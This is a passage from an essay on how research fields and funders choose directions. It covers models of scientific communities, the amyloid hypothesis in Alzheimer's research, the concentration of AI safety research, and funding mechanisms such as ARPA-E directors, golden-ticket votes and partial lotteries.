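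Zollman then simulated larger groups in different communication networks, including a ring, where each researcher hears only from two neighbours, and a fully connected group, where everyone hears from everyone. The new option succeeds 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, and researchers try their preferred option 1,000 times in each round. With ten researchers, the ring settles on the better option about 97% of the time and the fully connected group about 89% of the time. The ring is much slower because accurate results spread through it as slowly as misleading ones.

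In a 2010 version of the model, stubbornness had a similar benefit. Researchers who began with strong opinions kept testing an option after a few bad results, and with such researchers it was better for everyone to hear all the results. Combining strong opinions with poor communication was harmful, because many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. The field needs variety for long enough to test the options properly, but it also needs to use what it learns. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by preserving temporary variety.

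#### How far the result extends

A 0.1 percentage point difference between the options is very small. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with other values. With ten researchers making 1,000 attempts a round, raising the better option's success rate to 51% reduced the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points. At 52.5% and above, the advantage disappeared.

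Larger groups also gained little accuracy when researchers shared results with fewer colleagues. With 100 researchers and the original difference between the options, the ring chose correctly 100% of the time, compared with 99.12% for the fully connected group, but it took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20. The ring helped most when researchers collected little data in each round, since small samples are more likely to give misleading results.

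Limiting communication helps only when a field has few researchers, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. Parts of AI safety arguably fit this description, especially where researchers are preparing for systems that don't exist yet. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it strange to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. They suggest instead that the field require more data before rejecting an idea, or encourage some people to keep exploring an option that looks worse. Zollman (2025) has since written that network research shows no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members believe.

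Step 4 is probably the most useful part of the model for a funder, and it doesn't depend on how people communicate. A field can recover from a wrong consensus if somebody keeps testing the rejected option. After the ALPAC report, few American researchers in machine translation could afford to do that.

Zollman's model also leaves out the risk that agreement in a consensus exercise can seem much better supported than it is. The researchers in the model share experimental results, which become more reliable as they accumulate. But members of a Delphi panel mostly share opinions, which may rest on the same few papers.

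### Searching an unknown landscape

Both models so far give researchers two options. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models a field with thousands of possible approaches, each represented by a square on a 101-by-101 grid. A square's height represents how significant a finding that approach would yield. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills, and researchers know only the squares that they or others have visited.

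Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of researcher. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to climb. "Followers" prefer higher neighbouring squares that somebody has already visited. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited. In the simulations, mavericks did far better than the others. They also reported that a few mavericks made followers more productive by leading them to better areas. Since maverick research probably costs more, they suggested that the best community would contain many followers and a few mavericks.

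In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) report programming errors in the code behind this result, which would otherwise have supported a small budget for unconventional work. Controls stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. Followers accepted a visited square of equal height when they should have required a higher one, so most of them stepped back and forth between the same two squares. The table compares groups of ten before and after the corrections, with times averaged over the groups that found both peaks.

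| Type of researcher | Found both peaks, 2009 | Average steps, 2009 | Found both peaks, 2015 | Average steps, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | n/a | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The two sets of simulations also differ in other ways, such as when a run ended, so the errors may not explain every change, but they explain most of the mavericks' apparent advantage. Mavericks also no longer appeared to help followers. One hundred followers explored 23% of the significant squares on their own, and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group explored more only because the mavericks explored some squares themselves.

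Alexander and colleagues don't deny that variety can help, but they object more broadly that whether it does depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows in advance. When they tried landscapes where changing one part of an approach could completely alter the value of the other parts, copying a colleague's successful change gave no overall advantage. On smoother landscapes, where similar approaches have similar value, copying cut the time needed by roughly half or more.

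Other landscape models give the original idea more support. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, changed assumptions she considered implausible and found that explorers and followers can do better together. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found a benefit from variety only when the problems were hard enough. Almost any sensible group can solve an easy problem, so variety adds little there. Pöyhönen's finding fits the limits on Zollman's result, although the two models represent difficulty differently.

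### Adding a central funder

Researchers in these landscape models can pursue any approach they like, but real researchers usually need funding. The philosopher Shahar Avin addressed this in simulations published in 2019, in which a central funder chooses which researchers may explore. The value of an approach could also change over time. For example, repeating a discovery is worth little.

Avin modelled peer review by having the funder choose the most promising proposals in areas the community already knew something about. He compared this with choosing at random and with methods that combined the two. On large landscapes, the methods with a random element did significantly better than peer review. Reviewers kept sending people to familiar areas where the best discoveries had already been made, while under random selection some people went to areas that nobody had thought to recommend. The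 advantage depended on the size of the landscape, since a community can soon see most of a small one.

Avin's comparison somewhat underrates reviewers by assuming that they can't assess anything far from existing work. Real reviewers seem to know something about a proposal's prospects, since NIH scores are modestly linked to later results. The better reviewers can judge unfamiliar proposals, the more a lottery loses by ignoring them. Avin's results are therefore stronger support for choosing randomly among proposals that reviewers can't tell apart than for using a lottery for everything.

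A consensus exercise could lead many funders to favor the same familiar approaches. Researchers can apply elsewhere if only one funder does this, but if every funder uses the same list of priorities, an approach missing from it may get no funding. The harm would be small if funders treated the list as one source of advice among several.

### Research on existential risk

The philosopher Adrian Currie (2019) applied this kind of thinking to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He argued that research on them needs to be unusually creative, meaning, roughly, that the research community should explore possibilities far from established work and not just refine that work. Many of these risks come from new technologies, have no close precedent and span several disciplines. Researchers also can't compare theories about a catastrophe by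 causing it repeatedly and checking which theory predicts it best.

Currie also argued that contemporary science does little to encourage such creativity, because researchers need to keep publishing and winning grants. More broadly, he claimed that no single system of incentives suits every kind of science. A field should adapt its incentives to its problems, so a science of existential risk should reward exploration more than, say, a mature branch of chemistry does.

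The evidence about reviewers gives this some support. Reviewers tend to give highly novel work lower scores, and it tends to be cited more slowly, so a researcher who needs a new grant every few years has good reason to avoid it.

Journals already reward novelty in one sense, since they prefer new findings to repetitions of old ones, and *Novelty versus Replicability* suggests that this preference may be too strong. A field can have this problem and still explore too little, because a finding can be new enough to publish without departing much from existing work. A funder who simply offered more money for "novel" research might therefore get more small variations and fewer checks on earlier results.

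Currie's description also fits some problems better than others. Working out how a future AI system might deceive its developers calls for wide exploration. Preventing a model under test from reaching other people's computers may mostly call for careful engineering, and the best approach may already be known. A field with a few hundred researchers also can't give every original idea a proper trial, and if it tries, it could end up with many projects that all lack the critical mass to succeed.

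AI safety began outside the academic system that Currie criticises. MIRI worked outside universities, and private donors paid for much of the field's early research, yet MIRI eventually turned away from technical work. This is only weak evidence against Currie, since most long shots are expected to fail. But it suggests that freedom from ordinary academic incentives isn't enough, and that somebody also has to decide when an unconventional approach has had a fair trial.

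Finally, exploration can be dangerous. In all these models, researchers who choose badly lose only time. But a biologist who looks for unexpected ways to make a virus more infectious might find one, and others could misuse the result. For such work, funders need to assess an experiment's possible harm before they reward its originality.

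## Whether consensus crowds out neglected research

Critics of consensus exercises worry that they draw effort away from neglected bets, which are research directions with few people and little money that a minority of experts think could matter greatly. Crowding out is the loss of effort on one direction because a consensus drew money, people or prestige to another. The argument that consensus exercises crowd out valuable research has four premises:

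1. Consensus exercises move money, people or prestige.
2. They favour familiar directions.
3. The resources they move would otherwise have gone to neglected bets.
4. Some of those bets would have paid off.

A consensus list does harm only if all four conditions hold, and the harm is small if any of them holds only weakly. For example, a list that moves 1% of a field's budget can't crowd out much research, however conventional the list is.

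### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

Critics of scientific consensus often cite Alzheimer's research. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the disease starts with a build-up of amyloid-beta, a protein fragment found in clumps in patients' brains, and that the death of brain cells and dementia follow. Hardy later recalled that their article took perhaps a week to write and that he meant it as "a framework for a research agenda", according to *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis* (2024). *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease* credits the idea with focusing a field that had dozens of unrelated theories, but argues that it then dominated peer reviewers' opinions and held back alternatives.

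The amyloid hypothesis attracted a large share of Alzheimer's drug trials. Of 221 trials of drugs meant to change the course of the disease, registered from 2002 through 2012, 145 (66%) targeted amyloid, according to *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*. Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, classified 497 trials that ended between 2010 and May 2026 and found that only 31% targeted amyloid.

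The fall from 66% to 31% exaggerates how much the field diversified. Guth's total includes 93 trials of drugs that act on the brain's chemical messengers, many of them treatments for symptoms. Without those trials, amyloid's share is 38%. Amyloid was also the target in 11 of the 12 largest trials, each with at least 1,300 participants, so its share of patients and money was probably higher than its share of trials.

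*Infectious hypothesis of Alzheimer disease* reports that the NIH was spending $2.3 billion on Alzheimer's research around 2020, but a negligible amount on the alternative hypothesis that viruses or bacteria contribute to the disease.

Guth blames grant panels and journal boards full of people who had built their careers on amyloid, and companies that didn't want to write off what they had already spent. As evidence, he notes that the 12 largest trials all began after good journals had published other explanations. This is weak evidence, because most large fields have published alternatives at any given time, and a published idea may be many years away from a drug ready for a trial of 1,300 people.

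His data also weaken the claim that amyloid crowded out a cure. The other 344 trials nearly all failed too, including recent trials of drugs that reached their intended targets in the body without helping patients. More trials of these approaches would not obviously have produced a treatment. But over 16 years, only 22 trials targeted inflammation in the brain and only 26 targeted metabolism. Drug trials also depend on decades of laboratory work, and the alternatives may have had too little of that as well.

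#### The defence of amyloid

Two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain have strengthened the case that Alzheimer's researchers were right to concentrate on amyloid. *A peek into the pipeline* (Dewachter, Höglinger and colleagues, 2025) describes lecanemab and donanemab as the first drugs shown to change the course of the disease. American regulators approved them in 2023 and 2024. In lecanemab's main trial, patients on the drug declined 27% less over 18 months than those on placebo. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and Guth doubts that a benefit this size matters to patients.

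The genetic evidence is stronger. Some inherited mutations that increase amyloid production cause dementia in middle age, while a rare mutation that reduces it seems to protect people. Schneider-Joseph's *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis* responds to familiar objections, such as fraud in some of the research and the weak correlation between patients' amyloid levels and their impairment.

The early trials may also have treated people too late. Guth describes research on families with inherited Alzheimer's, in which brain changes begin 15 to 25 years before symptoms. In 2025, an extension of a trial in such families gave the first evidence that removing amyloid before symptoms appear may delay dementia. It used an antibody that had failed in people who were already ill. If this result holds up, the field's main mistake was the timing of treatment, and spreading money across other targets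 would not have corrected it.

The neglected research on infections produced mixed results in 2025. The antiviral drug valacyclovir did not slow decline in a trial of 120 people with early Alzheimer's disease and signs of past herpes infection. But a study in Wales found that a shingles vaccine seemed to prevent about a fifth of new dementia diagnoses over seven years. Only people born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for the vaccine, so researchers compared people born just before and just after that date. The vaccine may work through some broader effect on the immune system, so the result doesn't prove that a virus causes Alzheimer's. It does suggest that research on infections deserved more than a negligible share of the budget, especially since the Welsh study used existing health records and was cheap.

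The amyloid case shows that a dominant theory can leave other ideas underfunded. It is much weaker evidence about consensus exercises, because the theory spread through a short article by two scientists and thousands of later decisions by reviewers, companies and regulators. Some organised advice favoured more variety. The US National Institute on Aging announced a special interest in proposals on infections, and an expert advisory board used *Key considerations for combination therapy in Alzheimer's clinical trials* to call for research on a wider range of non-amyloid targets.

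### Whether consensus exercises move anything

How much an exercise affects research depends largely on whether a funder follows its recommendations. Astronomy's decadal surveys guide NASA's spending, whereas the conservation workshop had no grants to give. Recommendations without money behind them can only work by persuading scientists, which is hard.

In 2020 the economist Kyle Myers estimated how hard it is to get scientists to change what they study. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets money aside for a topic and invites applications. Myers measured how much more money it took to attract scientists whose earlier work was less similar to the topic, and found that even a small change of direction required a substantial amount. The money may have been well spent, since the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive. But if established scientists need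 this much money to change topics, a published ranking alone probably won't pull many of them away from neglected work.

Researchers at AI companies may be just as hard to redirect. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field's research agendas, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on his researchers: "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

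Newcomers have less to give up than established researchers when choosing what to work on. The review's *Methodology* page puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, people who joined in the past three years make up about 42% of the field, even if nobody leaves. If consensus exercises steer AI safety researchers, they probably do so mainly by influencing what newcomers work on first.

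But newcomers may already know what is popular. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked roughly 125 alignment researchers which directions were promising and how they expected their colleagues to answer. Respondents predicted their colleagues' answers very accurately. They did much worse on other questions, such as whether most colleagues expected human-level AI within five years, so they were not simply good at guessing opinions. They knew which research their field favoured a year before O'Brien and colleagues published their ranking.

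A ranking could still affect funding by giving grant officers something to cite. An officer who wants to fund evaluations can point to a survey of experts, while one who prefers an unpopular theory has to defend a personal judgement. This seems plausible, but testing it would require asking grant officers what they would have funded without the ranking.

### Where AI safety researchers work

AI safety research is certainly concentrated. The table gives some of Arb Research's estimates of full-time staff.

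| Research agenda | What the researchers do | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by training them on judgements of their output | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour | 100 to 200 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | More than 100 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a deployed model | More than 100 |
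| Control | Get useful work from models that may be trying to cause harm | 5 to 50 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how different minds form concepts | 1 to 10 |
| Tiling agents | Study how an AI could modify itself without changing its goals | 1 to 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and what aligns them | 3 |

Eight of the review's theoretical agendas have staff estimates. These add up to between 14 and 73 people, some of whom may be counted twice because they work on more than one agenda.

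These figures are rough. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda and are not specialists in most of them. They used public information and say they mostly captured work that people can already write papers about, so they probably missed some of the most neglected research. They also left out misuse, policy and several other subjects.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. It also finds that most technical staff work on empirical topics, such as aligning language models and preventing users from getting round safeguards. Arb Research counts more than 500 people in iterative alignment alone, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 600. Its count is probably higher because it includes company teams whose work also makes models more useful to customers.

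#### Companies and funders

That overlap suggests a simpler explanation for the concentration than the influence of any consensus text. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so it would employ people to train and filter its models even if nobody had ever published a safety agenda. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI companies and well-funded non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done. *What just happened?* argues that a "pragmatic" style of alignment research helped the three leading companies develop more capable AI, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities work lost most of its meaning.

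Commercial demand explains the largest group well but interpretability less well, because companies can sell a model without understanding how it works inside. Commercial demand is also hard to separate from professional opinion, since the companies employ many of the experts a consensus exercise would consult.

A large funder can also have more influence than a list. The review lists Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as a funder of about two dozen agendas, and Open Philanthropy also paid for the review. In 2025 it offered $40 million for work in 21 areas. It supports some very small agendas, including the learning-theoretic one, so its influence doesn't always favour popular work. Small agendas like this could lose money quickly if its staff began to follow a consensus ranking closely. At present, the main evidence is that its choices are fairly broad.

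### Whether experts favour the familiar

Experts tend to prefer established research directions when they judge them one at a time. Berg and colleagues' respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work on improving current models. They were less keen on using AI to solve alignment, and least keen on theory. O'Brien and colleagues' low ranking for deep learning theory and reviewers' lower scores for highly novel proposals are consistent with this preference. Small fields can also drop out of a ranking because too few experts rate them.

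Yet Berg and colleagues' respondents generally didn't believe that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches to alignment well, or that research was on track to solve the problem. Experts can favor a conventional approach as a group and still think the field is missing something. If 60 of 100 researchers want more evaluations and the other 40 each want a different approach that nobody is trying, all 100 might agree that something is missing, but each missing approach would get only one vote. Asking experts what is promising will therefore produce a more conventional answer than asking the same experts what is missing.

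The survey has limits. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all the participants by posting on the forum LessWrong and offering to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. About 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and 18% said they were helping to lead an organisation. Berg and colleagues also work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment. They suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because these bring quick, measurable and prestigious results, but they didn't test that explanation.

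#### The charge that researchers avoid the hard problems

John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, makes a similar charge in *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from late 2024. He compares alignment researchers to the man in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. In his account, people who try the hardest problems usually make no progress, then leave or switch to easier ones. People who work on easier problems get results, which attract funders and newcomers. Over time the easy problems come to define the field, even if nobody decided they mattered most.

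If Wentworth's explanation is right, abolishing surveys and agenda-setting workshops would change little, because grants and jobs would still go to people with visible results. A consensus exercise could worsen this neglect by asking about tractability, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because researchers struggle to show progress on the problems Wentworth considers most important.

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the field was neglecting a specific problem. He expects that when an AI system becomes much more capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations but the good behaviour people trained into it will not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but once humans were clever enough to invent contraception, they used their abilities for their own purposes. Soares reviewed a series of research plans and argued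 that most of them didn't address this problem.

Both critics would like more support for the kind of theoretical work they have done themselves, though they may still be right. A bigger problem for a funder is that people who agree the field neglects hard problems may disagree about what to do instead. For example, Arb Research lists Soares among the critics of the natural abstractions agenda.

#### Convergence on better evidence

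Researchers may also have converged because they learned something. In 2014 nobody could experiment on a capable general-purpose AI system, so abstract theory was one of the few ways to prepare for one. Now researchers can train a language model, look for deception and publish the test. They would have moved towards experiments even without social pressure, because experiments can show that an idea is wrong.

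If researchers are following evidence rather than fashion, they should leave a popular direction when its results disappoint. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable features. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave them lower priority after they did poorly on practical tasks. That was a healthy sign, although Arb Research still listed 44 outputs on this kind of work from the same year, some of them critical.

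Alzheimer's research did worse on this test, at least judging by citations. Guth reports a study of 445 articles from 1992 to 2019 that cited Hardy and Higgins. Of these, 35% were positive about the amyloid hypothesis, 62% were neutral and only a few were sceptical. Researchers often cite a famous paper just to introduce a subject, so this doesn't show that they had ignored the failed trials. But readers of those articles would have seen little sign that the hypothesis was in trouble.

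The field can also take up a new subject quickly. In early 2025 researchers reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated ways. By the end of November, Arb Research had listed 17 outputs on this effect, known as emergent misalignment, and estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on it. This research is relevant to Soares's concern because it is about how training in one setting changes behaviour in another. Its rapid growth also fits Wentworth's account, because the experiments were fairly easy and produced striking results, while a difficult theory that might need ten years of work would not have spread so fast.

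### What the resources would otherwise have done

If a consensus exercise moves people into a familiar direction, whether this affects neglected research depends on what they would otherwise have done. An engineer who trains chatbots is unlikely to have become a theorist of self-modifying agents, and a company that hires ten evaluation specialists would probably not have hired ten mathematicians instead. Myers's result suggests that money usually moves people between nearby subjects. An exercise that promotes evaluations may therefore draw more people from interpretability or robustness than from the small theoretical agendas.

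The argument about crowding out is probably strongest for philanthropic money, which can shift further between research agendas. A foundation can choose between funding another evaluation team and funding three theorists, and the theorists may cost less. The smallest agendas could lose most of their staff if they lost a single grant.

A growing budget makes it easier to add favoured work without cutting anything else. NIH funding for Alzheimer's research grew about fivefold from 2011, to $2.3 billion, so the agency could have funded more research on infections without reducing anyone's grant. In AI, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies that Arb Research compares, so a company can support a neglected approach without taking people from a popular one.

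A consensus exercise can crowd out neglected research even when the field is growing. Suppose a field has 600 researchers, 60 of them on neglected bets, and grows to 900, with all 300 newcomers joining popular directions. If 30 of those newcomers would have joined the neglected bets without the exercise, those bets now have 60 people instead of 90, a third fewer. Comparing staff numbers before and after the exercise can't reveal this loss, because the neglected bets had 60 people both times.

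#### What happened when star scientists died

A 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin comes closer to measuring what a field's leaders keep out. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active, and compared their subfields with those of similar scientists who had lived. After one of these scientists died, collaborators published less in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the deceased published about 8% more articles there. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

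This evidence is unusually good because the deaths were unexpected. A scientist's death is unlikely to coincide with a new discovery in the subfield, so outsiders probably didn't enter because the subfield had become more promising. Few of the stars directly controlled grants or journals when they died. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They were less likely to enter after the death if the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or had influence over funding and publication.

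The study supports the idea that prestige can keep out useful work, but a consensus exercise could have a larger or smaller effect than a star scientist. Its ranking may be forgotten in a year, whereas a star may influence a small subfield for decades. But a ranking can also reach every funder in a field at once. Many of the outsiders in the study were also established scientists with other projects, and it is hard to know what they gave up to enter the new subfield.

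### Whether neglected bets pay off

Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, are a famous example of neglected research that succeeded. By the early 2000s, most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, which were easier to analyse and often worked better with the small data sets then available. In 2007 the organisers of a leading conference turned down a workshop on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, so the workshop's supporters held their own meeting nearby.

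In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a competition to identify objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Within a few years, most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

The minority working on neural networks survived because it had several sources of support. In the 1990s Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs built networks that read handwritten cheques, so a company had a reason to fund them. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small programme under Hinton, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group continued similar work in Switzerland. None of these researchers had to convince most of their colleagues first. IBM's statistical translation group had survived in much the same way.

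It is less clear that the majority's scepticism delayed the breakthrough by much. The 2012 network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and ran on graphics chips that had only recently become suitable for such work. Ten times as much money for neural networks in 1995 could not have bought those chips, though it might have paid for a large collection of images sooner. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the collection used in the competition, also had to overcome colleagues' doubts about whether it was worthwhile.

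The other difficulty is that people remember neural networks because they worked. A fair estimate of how often neglected bets pay off would also have to count the ideas that a few people pursued for thirty years without success, and hardly anyone writes the history of those failures. Most neglected ideas are probably neglected for good reason. The registry of Alzheimer's trials does include failures, and almost all of the alternatives to amyloid failed.

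Interpretability is the clearest case within AI safety of a direction that grew without much support from the early agendas. Its usefulness is still in dispute, and Google DeepMind, for example, was disappointed with one of the field's main tools. Its growth suggests that a direction can develop even when an agenda omits it, if it has a few able researchers and an employer willing to support them. The theoretical agendas have had less of both, and they lost their best-known institution when MIRI turned away from technical research.

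Crowding out neglected research can harm the field even when that research rarely succeeds, if a success would be valuable enough. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a consensus exercise moves $2 million from four neglected projects to favoured directions, where it buys one unit of progress. If each neglected project had a 2% chance of success, the exercise prevents 0.08 successes on average, and the field loses only if one success would be worth more than 12.5 units. If each had a 10% chance, the threshold would be 2.5 units.

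Supporters of theoretical alignment research would say it easily clears such a threshold, because a success could prevent a catastrophe that the favoured work would not. Sceptics would reply that the chance of success may be closer to one in a million than one in fifty, which would raise the threshold to 250,000 units. The calculation can't settle this, since nobody can reliably estimate the chance. But they disagree about the prospects of particular projects, and a funder can learn something about those by asking what each project would have achieved after two years if it were going well.

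## Ways of choosing research that protect minority views

A funder who can't estimate a neglected project's chance of success can still decide how many people its supporters have to convince. On an ordinary panel, a proposal needs the support of most reviewers. Some funders require only one person's support or leave part of the choice to chance, and a few try to draw out disagreements before anyone decides.

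### Programme managers who can overrule reviewers

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds high-risk energy research for the US government, asks outside experts to score proposals but leaves the choice largely to a programme director. Directors are technical experts on three-year appointments, so they don't need to choose safe projects to protect a long career at the agency.

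Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the directors' choices with reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015. If a programme funded nine projects, for example, they checked whether each was among the nine proposals with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% were outside this top group. The figure would have been about 69% if the directors had ignored the reviewers, so they did take some account of the scores.

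The directors favored proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer. In a statistical model that included each proposal's highest and lowest scores, a higher top score made funding more likely, while the lowest score made no clear difference. Among proposals with the same average score, directors also tended to prefer those that divided reviewers. On the five-point scale, a proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 2 was about 14 percentage points more likely to be funded than one with three scores of 3. This preference for divided reviews lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the effect of the top score became stronger.

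Another reason for directors to depart from reviewers' scores was to fund a varied set of projects. Reviewers could hardly take variety into account because each read only a few proposals. One battery programme funded work on new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium, so if one approach failed, the others could still have succeeded.

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the rest at producing publications, patent applications and commercial activity. This is encouraging, but the estimates are imprecise. The low-scoring projects could be anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely than the rest to produce a publication. Projects with a low minimum score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, although one difference like this among 15 comparisons could easily be due to chance.

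Equal results may mean that the directors spotted strengths the scores missed, or that the scores predict little among proposals this good, in which case many other choices would have done as well. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to fund the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down. The follow-up also ended within six years of the earliest projects, while the few very large successes ARPA-E hopes for could take decades. The paper discloses that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

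The agency's other features may matter as much as its directors' freedom to choose. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argue that directors also need authority to design programmes and manage projects actively, and that the model suits mission-oriented research on early-stage technologies. A foundation that gave its directors only the power to overrule reviewers would be adopting a small part of the model.

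### One strong supporter

A funder can also give this power to the reviewers. Denmark's Villum Foundation has done this since 2017 in the Villum Experiment, which awards grants of 1 to 2 million Danish kroner for up to two years. The foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025* (2025) argues that panels deciding by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that look unripe, too risky or even naive.

The Villum Foundation (2024) has three reviewers from outside Denmark score each proposal without knowing who wrote it or conferring with each other. Each reviewer may also cast a single decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one, according to *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025). Other funders call this vote a golden ticket or wildcard.

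Requiring support from only one of three reviewers, rather than two, can greatly improve an unusual proposal's chances. If only one expert in twenty would see its merit, the chance that at least two reviewers support it is 0.7%, but the chance that at least one does is 14%. The same figures apply to a bad proposal that one expert in twenty mistakes for a brilliant one, so the rule improves the choice only if lone enthusiasts are right more often than a random pick would be. Limiting how many proposals each reviewer can back this way helps somewhat, because a reviewer with only one vote has to decide which idea most deserves it.

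The timing of the vote also affects whether it protects unpopular ideas. CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel*, a guide from a coalition of organisations trying to reform research assessment, discusses letting reviewers wait to vote until after the panel has met. They would then avoid wasting the vote on a proposal that would win anyway, but they might be afraid to back their favourite after hearing that everyone else dislikes it. Villum avoids this problem by banning reviewers from conferring.

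We don't yet know whether the decisive votes have led to better research. Researchers at Aarhus University have a grant to study the scheme's effects, and the Villum Foundation expects to need some years to learn whether it produces new ideas. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) examines who receives money, which is easier to measure than what they discover.

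The small number of decisive votes makes it hard to tell whether the projects they fund are more likely to have a major success. Villum's panel had 21 members in 2025, so it could cast at most 21 decisive votes that year. If ordinary projects had a 10% chance of a major success and projects with a decisive vote had a 20% chance, a study would need about 200 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. At 21 a year, Villum would take more than nine years to fund that many by decisive vote.

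### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove unsuitable proposals and sometimes pick a few outstanding ones, then the funder draws the remaining winners at random. This fits evidence that reviewers can recognise weak proposals but struggle to rank good ones. In Avin's simulations, methods with some randomness also did better because they sent researchers to unfamiliar areas.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for potentially transformative ideas. A panel checks whether each anonymous proposal is viable and fits the scheme, and the council draws winners from those that pass. In a survey of applicants that Mengyao Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63% considered the lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not, but only 40% favoured one for other kinds of grant. Past winners were more supportive.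 Most respondents reported spending as long on their applications as they would have without a lottery, so it doesn't seem to have saved applicants much time.

From 2017 to 2020, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation used a partial lottery in a programme for daring research ideas. A jury chose its favourites, and the foundation then drew additional winners at random from the other proposals the jury considered fundable. If the favourites later did no better than the lottery winners, the jury's finer distinctions probably added little. The groups were small, however, so only a large difference would be convincing.

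The British Academy introduced a partial lottery in 2022 for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences. It has since reported more awards to researchers from ethnic minorities and to institutions it had rarely funded. The mix of applicants also changed, so comparing awards before and after can't isolate the effect of the lottery.

Evaluations in all three countries have focused on fairness, workload and whether applicants accept the procedure. They offer much less evidence about whether lotteries lead to better discoveries.

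Choosing among similar proposals by lottery would probably reduce citations only slightly. At the US National Institutes of Health, a score ten percentile points worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations. If a funder could support half the proposals within a ten-point band and drew them at random instead of taking the better half, their average score would be 2.5 points worse, so those grants would receive about 4% fewer citations.

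A lottery doesn't help a proposal that reviewers exclude before the draw, which can happen to an unfamiliar idea if enough reviewers share a bias against it. A golden ticket could still get the proposal funded if one reviewer doesn't share that bias.

### The policy Delphi

In 1970, the American computer scientist Murray Turoff proposed a variant of Delphi called the policy Delphi. Its organisers look for the strongest opposing positions on a question and the reasons behind them. Turoff meant it to inform decision-makers rather than to make decisions for them.

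The organisers first set out the issue and the options, then ask participants for their initial positions. Participants usually rate how desirable and feasible each option is, how important each argument is and how confident they are in each factual claim. Turoff preferred scales without a neutral point, which force people to lean one way or the other. When ratings split, the organisers ask each side for its reasons, circulate them, and have everyone assess the arguments before reconsidering the options.

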